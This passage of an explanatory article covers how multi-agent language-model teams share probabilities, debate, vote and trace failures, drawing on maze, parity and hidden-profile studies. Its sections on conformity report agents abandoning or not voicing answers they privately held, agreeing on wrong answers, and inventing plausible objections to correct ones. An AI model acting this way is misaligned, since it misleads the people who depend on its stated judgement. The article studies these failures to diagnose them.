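Take three bits with the values $+1, -1, +1$ and the weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The products are $S_1 = +1$, $S_2 = -1$ and $S_3 = -1$.

| Round | Speaker | What the speaker can now work out | Probability of "yes" |
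|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | $S_1 = +1$, from her first bit | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| 2 | Bob | $S_2 = -1$, from her report and his bit | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 |
| 3 | Alice | $S_3 = -1$, from his report and her other bit | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |

Alice also knows the third bit at the start, but can't use it yet. The third product depends on Bob's bit, so to her it is equally likely to be positive or negative. When she sends 0.70, Bob can tell that her first bit is $+1$, because otherwise she would have sent 0.30. Alice can then infer from Bob's 0.55 that the second product is negative, since a positive one would have given 0.85. Her final 0.45 changes the decision from "yes" to "no".

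Now suppose the agents send only decisions. Alice says "yes". Bob's probability is 0.85 or 0.55, depending on his bit, so he says "yes" either way. Alice learns nothing about his bit, so she says "yes" again, and further rounds change nothing.

The next table gives the full probability for every combination of the other two bits when the first bit is $+1$. When the first bit is $-1$, each probability $p$ becomes $1-p$ and each decision reverses.

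| Second bit | Third bit | Probability of "yes" with all the evidence | Best decision | Decision the agents repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| −1 | +1 | 0.45 | no | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | yes | yes |

Agents that send only decisions therefore fail to choose the best option in a quarter of cases. Repeating the first decision is still right 70% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the best option, because the options in those cases are almost equally likely to be right.

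The result depends on the first weight being larger than the second. If the second were larger, Bob's bit could reverse the decision, and "yes" or "no" would reveal that bit. The weights must also let the listener tell from a single number which products are positive, and the agents must send enough digits. If the weights halve at each step, starting from 0.25, the tenth report differs from the ninth by only about 0.0005, so agents that round to whole percentages would lose the later evidence.

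The agents wouldn't need probabilities in this small task, because Alice could send both her bits in one message and Bob could calculate 0.45 himself. The bits stand in for evidence that is much too large to send, which is the case Shi and colleagues are interested in.

They also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on a version with 30 bits. Over five rounds, the networks that sent probabilities came close to the lowest possible error, while those that sent decisions stopped improving, as the theory predicts.

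### How a biased report misleads the next agent

These calculations assume that every agent sends exactly what it has worked out. Shi and colleagues model two ways in which it might not. An agent can be too confident or too cautious, and it can anchor on the previous report, which means that it moves its own number towards the one it has just received. They write the biased report as

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{1}{2} + c\left(p_k - \frac{1}{2}\right) + \lambda\left(p_{k-1} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

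Here $p_k$ is the probability the agent should send, $c$ is its confidence scale and $\lambda$ is the strength of the anchoring. An unbiased agent has $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$.

Suppose Bob has a confidence scale of 0.8 and an anchoring strength of 0.9. He should answer Alice's 0.70 with 0.55, but he sends

$$0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.20 = 0.72.$$

Alice knows that an unbiased Bob could only have sent 0.55 or 0.85. She assumes he meant 0.85, the nearer of the two, and concludes that the second product is positive. She then uses her own third bit to arrive at 0.95, although the evidence supports 0.45. If she and Bob had exchanged only decisions, she would still have chosen "yes", but she wouldn't have been 95% sure.

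Only fairly strong anchoring has this effect here. Shi and colleagues show that Alice misreads the second report in half of all cases if

$$|c + \lambda - 1|\,\alpha_1 > c\,\alpha_2.$$

With these weights and a confidence scale of 0.8, misreading starts once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8. Two biases can also cancel out. If $c = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the left side of the formula is zero and Alice always identifies the right product, although Bob's numbers are still not calibrated.

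Bias also does damage when the listener takes the number as a probability instead of trying to decode it. An unbiased second report would lower the average squared error by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Bob's biased reports are off by 0.11 or 0.17, depending on his bit, which adds back 0.0205 on average and removes almost all the benefit of hearing from him.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models another influence, a persistent pull towards an agent's fixed opinion, which never appears in its messages. This pull would be harder to spot from a transcript, because such an agent may send the same numbers as one with strong evidence.

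### Correcting each report

If Alice knew Bob's two biases, she could solve the equation and recover 0.55 from 0.72. The correction by Shi and colleagues does this without knowing the biases. It needs labelled transcripts, which are conversations about past tasks whose right answers are known, and it fits one correction for each round:

1. The first agent looks at its evidence for every past task and writes its raw probabilities.
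2. A program fits a function that turns these raw probabilities into ones that match the right answers as well as possible.
3. The program replaces the first agent's reports with the corrected ones and passes them to the second agent.
4. The second agent combines each corrected report with its own evidence and writes new raw probabilities.
5. The program fits a second function, which takes both the new raw report and the corrected report before it.
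6. The agents continue in turn until the last round, with a new function for each round. On new tasks, the program applies the saved functions in the same order.

The program measures the match with a score, such as the Brier score, that is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. In the parity task, claims that follow the pair 0.70 and 0.72 are true 55% of the time, so the fitted function sends 0.55. The program must fit the functions in order, because the second agent's raw answers depend on whether it has seen a raw or a corrected first report.

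Shi and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough function, this correction recovers the ideal probabilities in the parity task for any $\lambda$ and any positive $c$. It also works for other kinds of bias, as long as different beliefs still lead to different reports after the same previous message. If Bob repeats whatever Alice sends, his number contains no information about his own evidence, and no correction can recover it.

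The corrections in the previous section use only an agent's own stated number. That is enough to fix a wrong confidence scale, but correcting for anchoring generally requires the previous report too, and therefore more data. If each number is sorted into ten bands, there are 100 combinations for each round of a yes-or-no question, so 1,000 past claims provide only ten per combination on average. A small neural network can partly make up for this by treating similar combinations alike.

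### Probabilities in the maze

Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on the six-by-six mazes of Davidson and colleagues, in which each agent sees half the cells. They used only mazes with one correct route, and the agents had to agree on it one move at a time. At each step, the agents exchanged four messages and then made the move the last speaker favoured most, and the run ended if that move was wrong.

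The first experiments used small transformers trained on about two million examples of maze positions. Agents that sent probabilities solved more mazes than those that sent decisions, and they improved with every round, while the others hardly improved. In one difficult position, the first agent gave 49% to moving right and 39% to moving down, the correct move. The second agent, which could see other cells, gave 89% to moving down, and the first then raised its own probability for that move to 99%. If the first agent had sent only its favourite move, it would have hidden how uncertain it was.

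When Shi and colleagues distorted the probabilities with the formula above, success dropped sharply and kept falling with each round. Correcting each report on its own recovered much of the loss caused by wrong confidence. When the reports also had an anchoring bias, a correction that took the previous report into account restored success almost to its original level. This is good evidence that the method removes the biases it was designed for, but Shi and colleagues had added those biases themselves, and the networks had been trained to read each other's messages.

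Pretrained language models are a harder test because they weren't trained to use a partner's probabilities. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, which all predate the GPT-6 generation. They ran each setup ten times on each of 30 mazes and fitted the corrections on 100 other mazes.

Asking for probabilities achieved little on its own. Pairs that sent verbalized probabilities did slightly better than pairs that sent decisions with GPT-4.1-mini, and about the same or worse with the other three models. For all four models, correcting the probabilities at least doubled the share of mazes solved after four rounds. Correction also brought the reports closer to conversation calibration.

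A modest improvement in single decisions is enough to double the score, because crossing such a maze from corner to corner takes at least ten correct moves in a row. If each move is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a pair completes about 11% of ten-move mazes. At 86% per move, it completes about 22%.

Sampled probabilities were less dependable than corrected ones. With ten runs per message, they helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did. GPT-5.4-nano did no better with sampled probabilities than with verbalized ones, and its average success was higher with corrected probabilities. Whenever its ten runs disagreed, its sampled probabilities were highly overconfident. Sampling also requires at least 400 model calls for a ten-move maze, compared with 40 for a single answer per message.

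### What the correction learned

The maze starts in the top left corner and ends in the bottom right, so 97% of correct moves go down or right. A correction could therefore raise the score just by learning to give less weight to "up" and "left", which has nothing to do with communication.

Shi and colleagues checked this with a naive rule. Whenever a model's favourite move was up or left, the rule replaced its report with 50% for down and 50% for right. It left other reports unchanged. For GPT-5.4-nano, this did about as well as the fitted correction, so most of that model's improvement may come from a fact about the mazes that one sentence in the prompt could have supplied. For GPT-5, the fitted correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests that the correction also preserved some useful information about the particular maze. They report this comparison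 for only two models. Mazes with the start and goal in random places would have been a better test.

Even with the correction, pairs of language models solved far fewer mazes than the small transformers trained on the task. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because the language models had no special training on these mazes, the correction can't add information that the reports lack, and the models may not reason well about the probabilities they receive. Pairs also scored well below one agent with the complete map, which may be partly because of the message format. Four probabilities give little information about where the walls are, so the receiving agent has to guess what its partner saw from how likely the partner thinks each move is.

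The method is harder to use outside puzzles because it needs labelled transcripts. In the mazes, a program can identify every correct move, and 100 mazes provide at least 1,000 labelled examples for each round. The refund team would need many past claims, such as "this call refunds the right amount", that tests had shown to be true or false. It would also need a fixed set of possible answers, but agents writing code can do many different things at each step. The functions might stop working when the developer replaces either model, since they correct for how one particular pair of models behaves. Collecting the data is realistic for a team that handles the same kind of yes-or-no question every day, such as whether a refund is valid.

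### Why full responses scored near zero

Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send their full responses, including explanations as well as probabilities. Pairs of either model then solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% alone when it has the complete map. Shi and colleagues conclude that more information doesn't necessarily help and that probabilities can work better than unrestricted language. Their test differs in several ways from the set-up used by Davidson and colleagues, although Shi and colleagues describe the two as the same.

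| | Earlier maze study | Test with full responses |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | its own map and the whole conversation | its own map, the moves so far and its partner's latest response |
| Length | up to 50 turns for the whole maze | four messages for each move |
| Who decides | both agents must agree on a move | the last speaker |
| Models | 32, including GPT-5 | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano |
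| Mazes solved completely | 1% for pairs of GPT-4.1-mini, 97% for pairs of GPT-5 | almost none |

The limited memory in the later test probably matters. Each response replaced the one before, so a description of the map was lost unless an agent repeated it. In the earlier study, an agent could describe its map once, and both agents could refer to the description for the rest of the run.

The choice of models matters even more. GPT-4.1-mini's failure here is no surprise, since it also failed almost every time in the earlier study, even with the whole conversation available. GPT-5 nearly always succeeded in that study, but Shi and colleagues didn't test it with full responses. Their result shows that two small models communicate badly in this format, but not that GPT-5 would do better with corrected probabilities than with an ordinary conversation. The earlier result suggests the opposite.

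It is also unclear whether GPT-5.4-nano failed to describe its map or failed to use its partner's description. Giving one agent both half-maps, as Davidson and colleagues did, would have distinguished between these two failures.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that restricting a conversation can help. A program steered discussions among agents that each held part of the evidence for a decision. Across 12 models, this made decisions more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion did, and some teams did better than agents that all had the full evidence. The program controls the discussion but does not reduce each message to probabilities.

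For the refund team, the choice depends on whether the relevant evidence fits in a message. "The function takes cents" is shorter than a list of probabilities and answers a question that might otherwise leave both agents at 50%. Probabilities are more useful when an agent's judgement rests on thousands of lines of code, or on records it isn't allowed to share. In those cases, the developer should compare corrected probabilities with plain decisions and with ordinary messages, using the model the team will run.

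## Weighing other agents' reports and reaching a decision

Suppose the orders agent thinks the refund function is equally likely to take cents or dollars. It asks two other agents, and both reply "cents, 70%". How confident it should now be in cents depends on how they each arrived at 70%.

If one agent read the function's comment and the other looked at past refunds, their evidence may be independent. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds:

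$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 5.4,$$

which is a probability of about 84%. If both agents read the same comment, the second reply adds nothing, and the orders agent should stay at 70%.

The agents' evidence often partly overlaps. Suppose both agents read the comment, which alone justifies 60% confidence, and each then found a separate clue that raised its confidence to 70%. Multiplying their odds counts the comment twice, so the orders agent has to divide once by the comment's odds of 1.5, which gives odds of about 3.6, or 78%. The same division corrects for a starting belief other than 50%, because the agents share that belief too.

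In all three cases, averaging the two numbers gives 70% and multiplying the odds gives 84%. No formula that uses only the numbers can be right every time, so agents have to include their sources in their reports, as the sample handoff message does by naming files and lines. If two messages cite the same lines, the receiver should count that evidence once. Different sources don't guarantee independence, though, since copies of one model may misread two files in the same way. Multiplying the odds also assumes that the agents are calibrated. If claims made at 70% come true only 60% of the time, two independent claims justify only 69% confidence.

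### From debate to voting

Instead of calculating an answer, agents can discuss the question until they settle on one. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential method. Several copies of a model first answer separately. Software then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's context and prompts it for an updated answer, and this step repeats.

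One question was about the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed 225, while the other correctly calculated 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but made a new mistake and answered 560. In the next round, it accepted 595.

The table shows the percentage of right answers with three copies of the ChatGPT model of the time and two rounds of debate.

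| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

Debate clearly beat the vote in arithmetic, but the four-point difference in school mathematics is within the margin of error. Debate also used at least twice as many model calls as the vote. Du and colleagues noticed that the agents tended to agree with each other, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

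In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them by counting the votes of five copies of a model before and after debate. In these results, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworked, the vote before debate was more accurate than the vote after two rounds. After five rounds, accuracy had fallen further, to 69.1%, only about 2 points above that of a single agent. On average, voting provided all of the gain over a single agent, and debate reduced it.

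The averages combine very different results from different tests. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 99% of arithmetic problems right by voting straight away and 67% after five rounds of debate. On professional medicine questions, the same agents scored about one percentage point higher with debate than without it. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate improved their medicine scores by up to two points. Teams in which a central agent merged everyone's answers each round did worse on average than a single agent.

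Most of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Choi and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter model on two of the tests, and debate again did no better than voting.

### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain this result with a simple model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

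Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right and two are wrong. That changes the weights to 9 and 6, which is still 60%. If all five answers happen to be right, each agent's chance of being right rises to 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 47%. In general, with a total weight of $W$, $n$ answers and a probability $p$ of being right, the expected new probability is

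$$\frac{Wp + np}{W + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Some debates lead agents to the truth and others lead them away from it, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

The martingale describes the average agent, but a team usually reports the result of a vote. In the example, the five agents' vote is right 68.3% of the time before the first round of discussion and 67.5% after it. The vote gets slightly worse because all five agents have seen the same answers, which makes them more likely to make the same mistake.

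The proof requires each agent to be, on average, as likely to be right as the agents it listens to. It also assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons, that every answer has equal influence and that no agent brings new evidence. Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts. But accuracy in arithmetic fell too far for a process that favors neither right nor wrong answers. Qwen alone was right 81% of the time, so some agents must have abandoned right answers because of the debate.

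Discussion can help when one of these assumptions fails. The agent that accepted 595 gems had seen a calculation it could check, and checking a calculation is often easier than finding the answer. Agents may also have different facts, or run different models that make different mistakes. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the theoretical model to include an agent's private critique of what it has read. Average accuracy then rises if the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does. The paper also describes training agents to produce such critiques.

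To measure the possible gain, Choi and colleagues had software freeze any agent that had reached the right answer. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. A real team can't do this because it would need to know the answer already. They also tested two usable versions. In one, agents kept their answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, they sometimes adopted the majority's answer. Both did better than ordinary debate, but the best average was 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

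### Giving confident agents more weight

If confident agents are right more often, a team can give their votes more weight. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss questions for up to three rounds and state their confidence each time. The team chose the answer with the largest total weight:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

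Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $p_i$ is its stated confidence, and $f$ turns that confidence into a weight. Stated confidences tend to be high, so $f$ spreads them out.

| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% to under 100% | 0.8 |
| 80% to under 90% | 0.5 |
| over 60% to under 80% | 0.3 |
| 60% or less | 0.1 |

If one agent says "cents" at 95% confidence and two say "dollars" at 85%, "dollars" wins the weighted vote 1.0 to 0.8. If the two "dollars" agents are only 70% confident, "cents" wins 0.8 to 0.6. Multiplying odds would lead to the same choices, provided the three agents are calibrated and have independent evidence.

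On 100 questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time and an ordinary majority vote 77.1%. Taking the most confident agent's answer gave only 74.7%, so a team that lets its most confident member decide can do worse than one that ignores confidence. The choice of models mattered more than the weights. Replacing the three different models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, while removing confidence lowered it by 1.3 points.

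Individual agents also improved in these discussions. ChatGPT rose from 71.0% to 77.0%, and the other two gained 3 to 5 points. This doesn't contradict the martingale argument, because the models differed from one another. The models had also received examples of human explanations that had corrected another agent's mistakes, and removing those examples lowered performance by 4.5 points.

*ReConcile* relies on the confidence that agents report. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) instead calculates confidence from token probabilities and tests two ways of sharing it with other agents. The first puts a score from 1 to 10 next to each answer. The second changes the receiving model's attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, so that text from confident agents has more influence. The second method requires access to the model's code.

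The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for three copies of Mistral-7B. The perfect score was 10 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one.

| Confidence score | Written in the prompt | Applied through attention |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary debate) | 53 | 53 |
| From token probabilities | 54 | 55 |
| Perfect | 57 | 67 |

Real scores helped little because they did not separate right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.63. But even perfect scores added only 4 points when agents read them as text, compared with 14 when the scores were applied through attention. Agents that read the scores as text mostly failed to use them. A developer who adds a probability field should therefore test whether the receiving agent acts on it.

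Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained small models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. They prove that debate, which otherwise leaves expected accuracy unchanged, improves it when agents weight answers by confidence and confident answers are more often right. They also started each debate with varied answers, sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

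With both changes, debate beat a majority vote on all six tests, by about 2 points on average. That is a modest gain for the extra computation. Five agents debating over five rounds produce 25 answers, not counting the extra samples or the training, while the vote used five answers. A vote over 25 answers would have been a fairer comparison.

Calibration matters most when two agents disagree and the team picks the more confident one. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o mini with Microsoft's Phi. On a general knowledge test, the pair was right 83.5% of the time with corrected confidence scores and 80.1% with raw ones. But on another test, GPT-4o mini's corrected confidence was far below Phi's even when GPT-4o mini was right, so the pair tended to choose the wrong agent's answer.

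*Remember and Reweight* (2026) judges each agent's reliability by how often it was right in similar past debates, instead of relying on self-assessment. The method labels an agent's answer as reliable if the agent has a good record, and adds no label if the record is inconclusive. Both this method and the corrections for anchoring require past debates with known answers.

A system can also use an agent's confidence to decide whether to hold a discussion. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), agents classified how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case changed 249 answers for the better and 236 for the worse. When the first agent was already confident, 62% of the changes were for the worse, often because a debater invented a plausible objection to a correct answer. Debating only the 14% of cases with the least certain answers avoided most of this damage.

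*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule. A leader answers alone, and consults other agents one at a time only if its token probabilities indicate doubt. The method used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. Yoa and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy is at least the product of three numbers: how often the leader is unsure, how often it then sees a right answer, and how much seeing one raises its chance of being right. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least 3 points. The proof assumes that consulting other agents does no harm when none of them is right, which the evidence on conformity makes doubtful. The rule also doesn't help when the leader is confident but wrong, because it then consults no one.

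### Agents that follow the group

Agents tend to become more confident as they talk, whether or not they are right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by about 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by about 10.5 points, to nearly 90%, in those that ended with a wrong one. Agents also became more confident after switching to a wrong answer. A confidence-weighted vote may therefore be less reliable at the end of a long discussion than at the start.

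Groups of agents also agree more readily than groups of people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave each agent a human participant's initial answer and let the agents discuss it. The agent groups reached unanimity far more often than the human groups had, and on one version of the task 74% of the agent groups agreed on a wrong answer. Part of the difference may be that about 20% of the people said nothing in the discussion, compared with 0.2% of the agents. The agents also started from people's answers, many of them wrong, so the 74% is not an estimate of how often agents err when they answer questions themselves.

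What agents say in a discussion can differ from what they would answer in private. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) asked agents for private answers while a few participants kept repeating a false claim. Agents that still knew the right answer often didn't defend it, and agents that had given it up rarely said so. Neither a larger group nor a more knowledgeable model prevented this. The result appears to conflict with *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which found that larger models conform less, according to the review in *CONCAT* (2026). Both findings can be true if larger models resist more often but still give in often enough to spoil a discussion.

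The main advantage of discussion over voting is that a minority with good reasons can sometimes correct a wrong majority. Discussion loses this advantage when the agents that are right stay silent. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models the outcome as a function of the accuracy of an agent working alone and the rate at which agents withhold disagreement.

Agents adopt some peers' answers more readily than others'. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave some agents false background material and had them debate with agents that had none. Agents without the material adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 10 to 32% of cases, depending on the test and setup, and the answer of an ordinary peer that disagreed with them in 26 to 71%. They could apparently detect some of the false claims, but far from all.

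A developer can measure conformity with a test from *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), in which a model sees seven peers give the same wrong answer before it answers the question itself. The developer should also ask the model each question without the peers' answers, to separate conformity from ignorance. For comparison, people under similar pressure in the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments gave the wrong answer about 32% of the time.

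### Facts that only one agent holds

Conformity is most harmful in a hidden profile, a group decision in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and facts known to only one member each favour the right one. Psychologists have used such tasks with people since 1985. According to a review of these studies cited by Babu and colleagues, groups spend much more time on what everyone knows than on what only one member knows.

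Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose between three places to go in an emergency. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. None of these four facts is enough to change the decision alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill and its driveway.

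Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Human groups also struggled on the three tasks they tried, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when everyone had all the facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado then looked for the stage at which the groups failed. The table shows the percent accuracy of four-agent groups on 18 of the tasks.

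| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have said | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and one doubt about the favourite, twice, then weighs the evidence and votes | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Software reveals every agent's facts at the start | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly because they didn't share them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy only to 47% on three tasks, which suggests that a rule about when to share works better than a general request. Sharing everything is practical only when each agent has a few facts, as here.

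Adding an agent that argues against the others raised the score of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49%, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31% on the same three tasks. Objections help a group that agrees too quickly, but can disrupt one that is already sharing facts.

Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models did so in 17 to 36% of episodes, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so those groups' discussions presumably tended to confirm the option that the shared facts favoured.

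The result for Mythos 5 shows that a current model can largely overcome the problem without special rules. It still scored about 15 points lower than a single agent on tasks with few, easily stated facts.

### When one source is unreliable

Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which an agent should distrust what it hears. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts told it about different but overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could identify the liar by noticing which scout contradicted the others.

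Anthropic compared the listener with two rules, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Telling an agent to be more sceptical or more trusting would not fix both problems. Suppose one report points one way and three point the other, and an agent follows the lone report with probability $t$. The agent is right with probability $t$ if the lone report contains the decisive fact, and with probability $1-t$ if that report is false. When the two situations are equally common, it is right half the time whatever $t$ is. Anthropic likewise compares trust to a dial that improves one result only by worsening the other.

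To do better in both situations, an agent has to tell them apart. One way is to check whether the other reports contradict the lone report or just don't mention its subject. In the emergency task, the other three agents didn't know that the dam was about to release water, but none of them denied it. In the test with scouts, honest reports eventually contradicted the lies. If one agent in the refund team cites a line that the others haven't read, they should read it before voting. If three agents have read that line and disagree with the fourth about what it contains, a script can print the line.

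An agent's past accuracy also helps others weigh its reports, but only in teams that work together long enough to build a record. Anthropic notes that human institutions have specific rules for such cases, as when courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents that meet for one task have no comparable record or rules unless a developer provides them.

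### Ending the discussion

A team also needs a rule for when to stop. The table compares five.

| Rule | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | Predictable cost | Stopping before a fact comes out, or continuing until agents follow each other |
| Consensus | Short discussions of easy questions | Unanimous mistakes |
| Vote | Low cost, and agents can vote before influencing each other | Ignoring a fact that only a minority holds |
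| Judge | Can weigh reasons instead of counting heads | A persuasive wrong argument |
| External check | Does not depend on the agents' opinions | Many questions have no such check |

More rounds do not reliably improve results. Besides the decline in Choi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4.1 groups did best on hidden profiles with 15 rounds and worse with 20, although that comparison covers only three tasks.

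Many systems, including *ReConcile*, stop the discussion when the agents reach consensus. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examined 1,963 questions on which agents disagreed at first. By the third round, the agents had all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 24%. On engineering questions, discussions that ended by consensus took fewer than two rounds on average, but 17% of the answers were wrong, and nothing distinguished them from the right ones.

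As an alternative, the paper proposes reporting a set of plausible answers instead of always choosing one. Past questions with known answers determine how large the set must be to contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. The team acts if the set contains only one answer and otherwise passes the question to a person. The 95% rate holds only if new questions resemble the past ones. It is also an average over all questions, so the answers the team acts on may be wrong more than 5% of the time.

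*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses two agents that argue before a judge, a separate agent or person that reads the arguments and decides. It finds that debate helps if agents argue more persuasively when they defend the right answer. This condition is plausible when the judge can check a calculation step by step, but less so when the judge has to take the facts on trust. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, plausible objections misled a judge in this way.

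Agreement is strong evidence only if the agents reached it separately. If five agents are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and all five independently give the same answer, the probability that they are right is 98.6%. If four of them copied the first, it is still 70%. The final transcript may not show how the agents reached agreement, because a group that was unanimous from the start and a group that was initially split three to two can produce the same one. Software should therefore save each agent's answer before it reads any messages, and save private answers again after each round.

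Agents that reach the same conclusion separately can still be relying on the same source, such as an outdated comment. The refund team should therefore run its 40-dollar test as soon as two agents disagree, and once before release even if no agents disagree.

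## Tracing a failure and repairing it

Suppose the 40-dollar test fails because the customer got 40 cents. The developer knows the team made a mistake, but not which message caused it. To find out, the developer can collect transcripts of failed and successful runs, look for the first wrong or missing message in the failed ones, change one thing, and run the team again with new seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as which version of a puzzle the agents get.

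### Finding the message to change

The first mistake matters most because everything after it can look sound. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find a route through a street map, and only the second copy could see the walls. It listed several walls with row and column swapped, so a wall at (3,1) became a wall at (1,3). The agents then asked each other questions, combined their maps and checked the route step by step, all using the wrong wall positions. A developer who read only the end of the transcript would see careful work and could miss the swapped coordinates.

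A missing message is harder to spot, but one way to find it is to list the facts the right answer depends on and note where each first appears. The refund task needs two facts, that totals are in dollars and that the function takes cents. If the second fact never appears, the payments agent failed to disclose it. If it appears but the code doesn't account for it, the orders agent failed to use it.

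Tracing a failure requires comparing failed runs with successful ones, because successful runs contain errors too. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 91.2% of 500 successful debates contained at least one error. A developer who reads only failed runs may spend time fixing a harmless error.

To isolate the effect of each change, the same study compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Sometimes, then, giving agents better access to evidence can repair a failure without changing how they communicate.

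The unchanged team has to run again as well, because some failed runs succeed by luck when repeated, as many of the group orders in *Worse Together* did. About 30 runs of each version are usually enough to detect a repair that raises success from 60% to 90%, but detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 runs of each.

A more direct test is to replace the suspect message in a saved transcript and let the agents continue from there several times. If they succeed much more often, the original message mattered. AGDebugger, a research tool from 2025, lets developers edit message histories this way.

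### Fourteen types of failure

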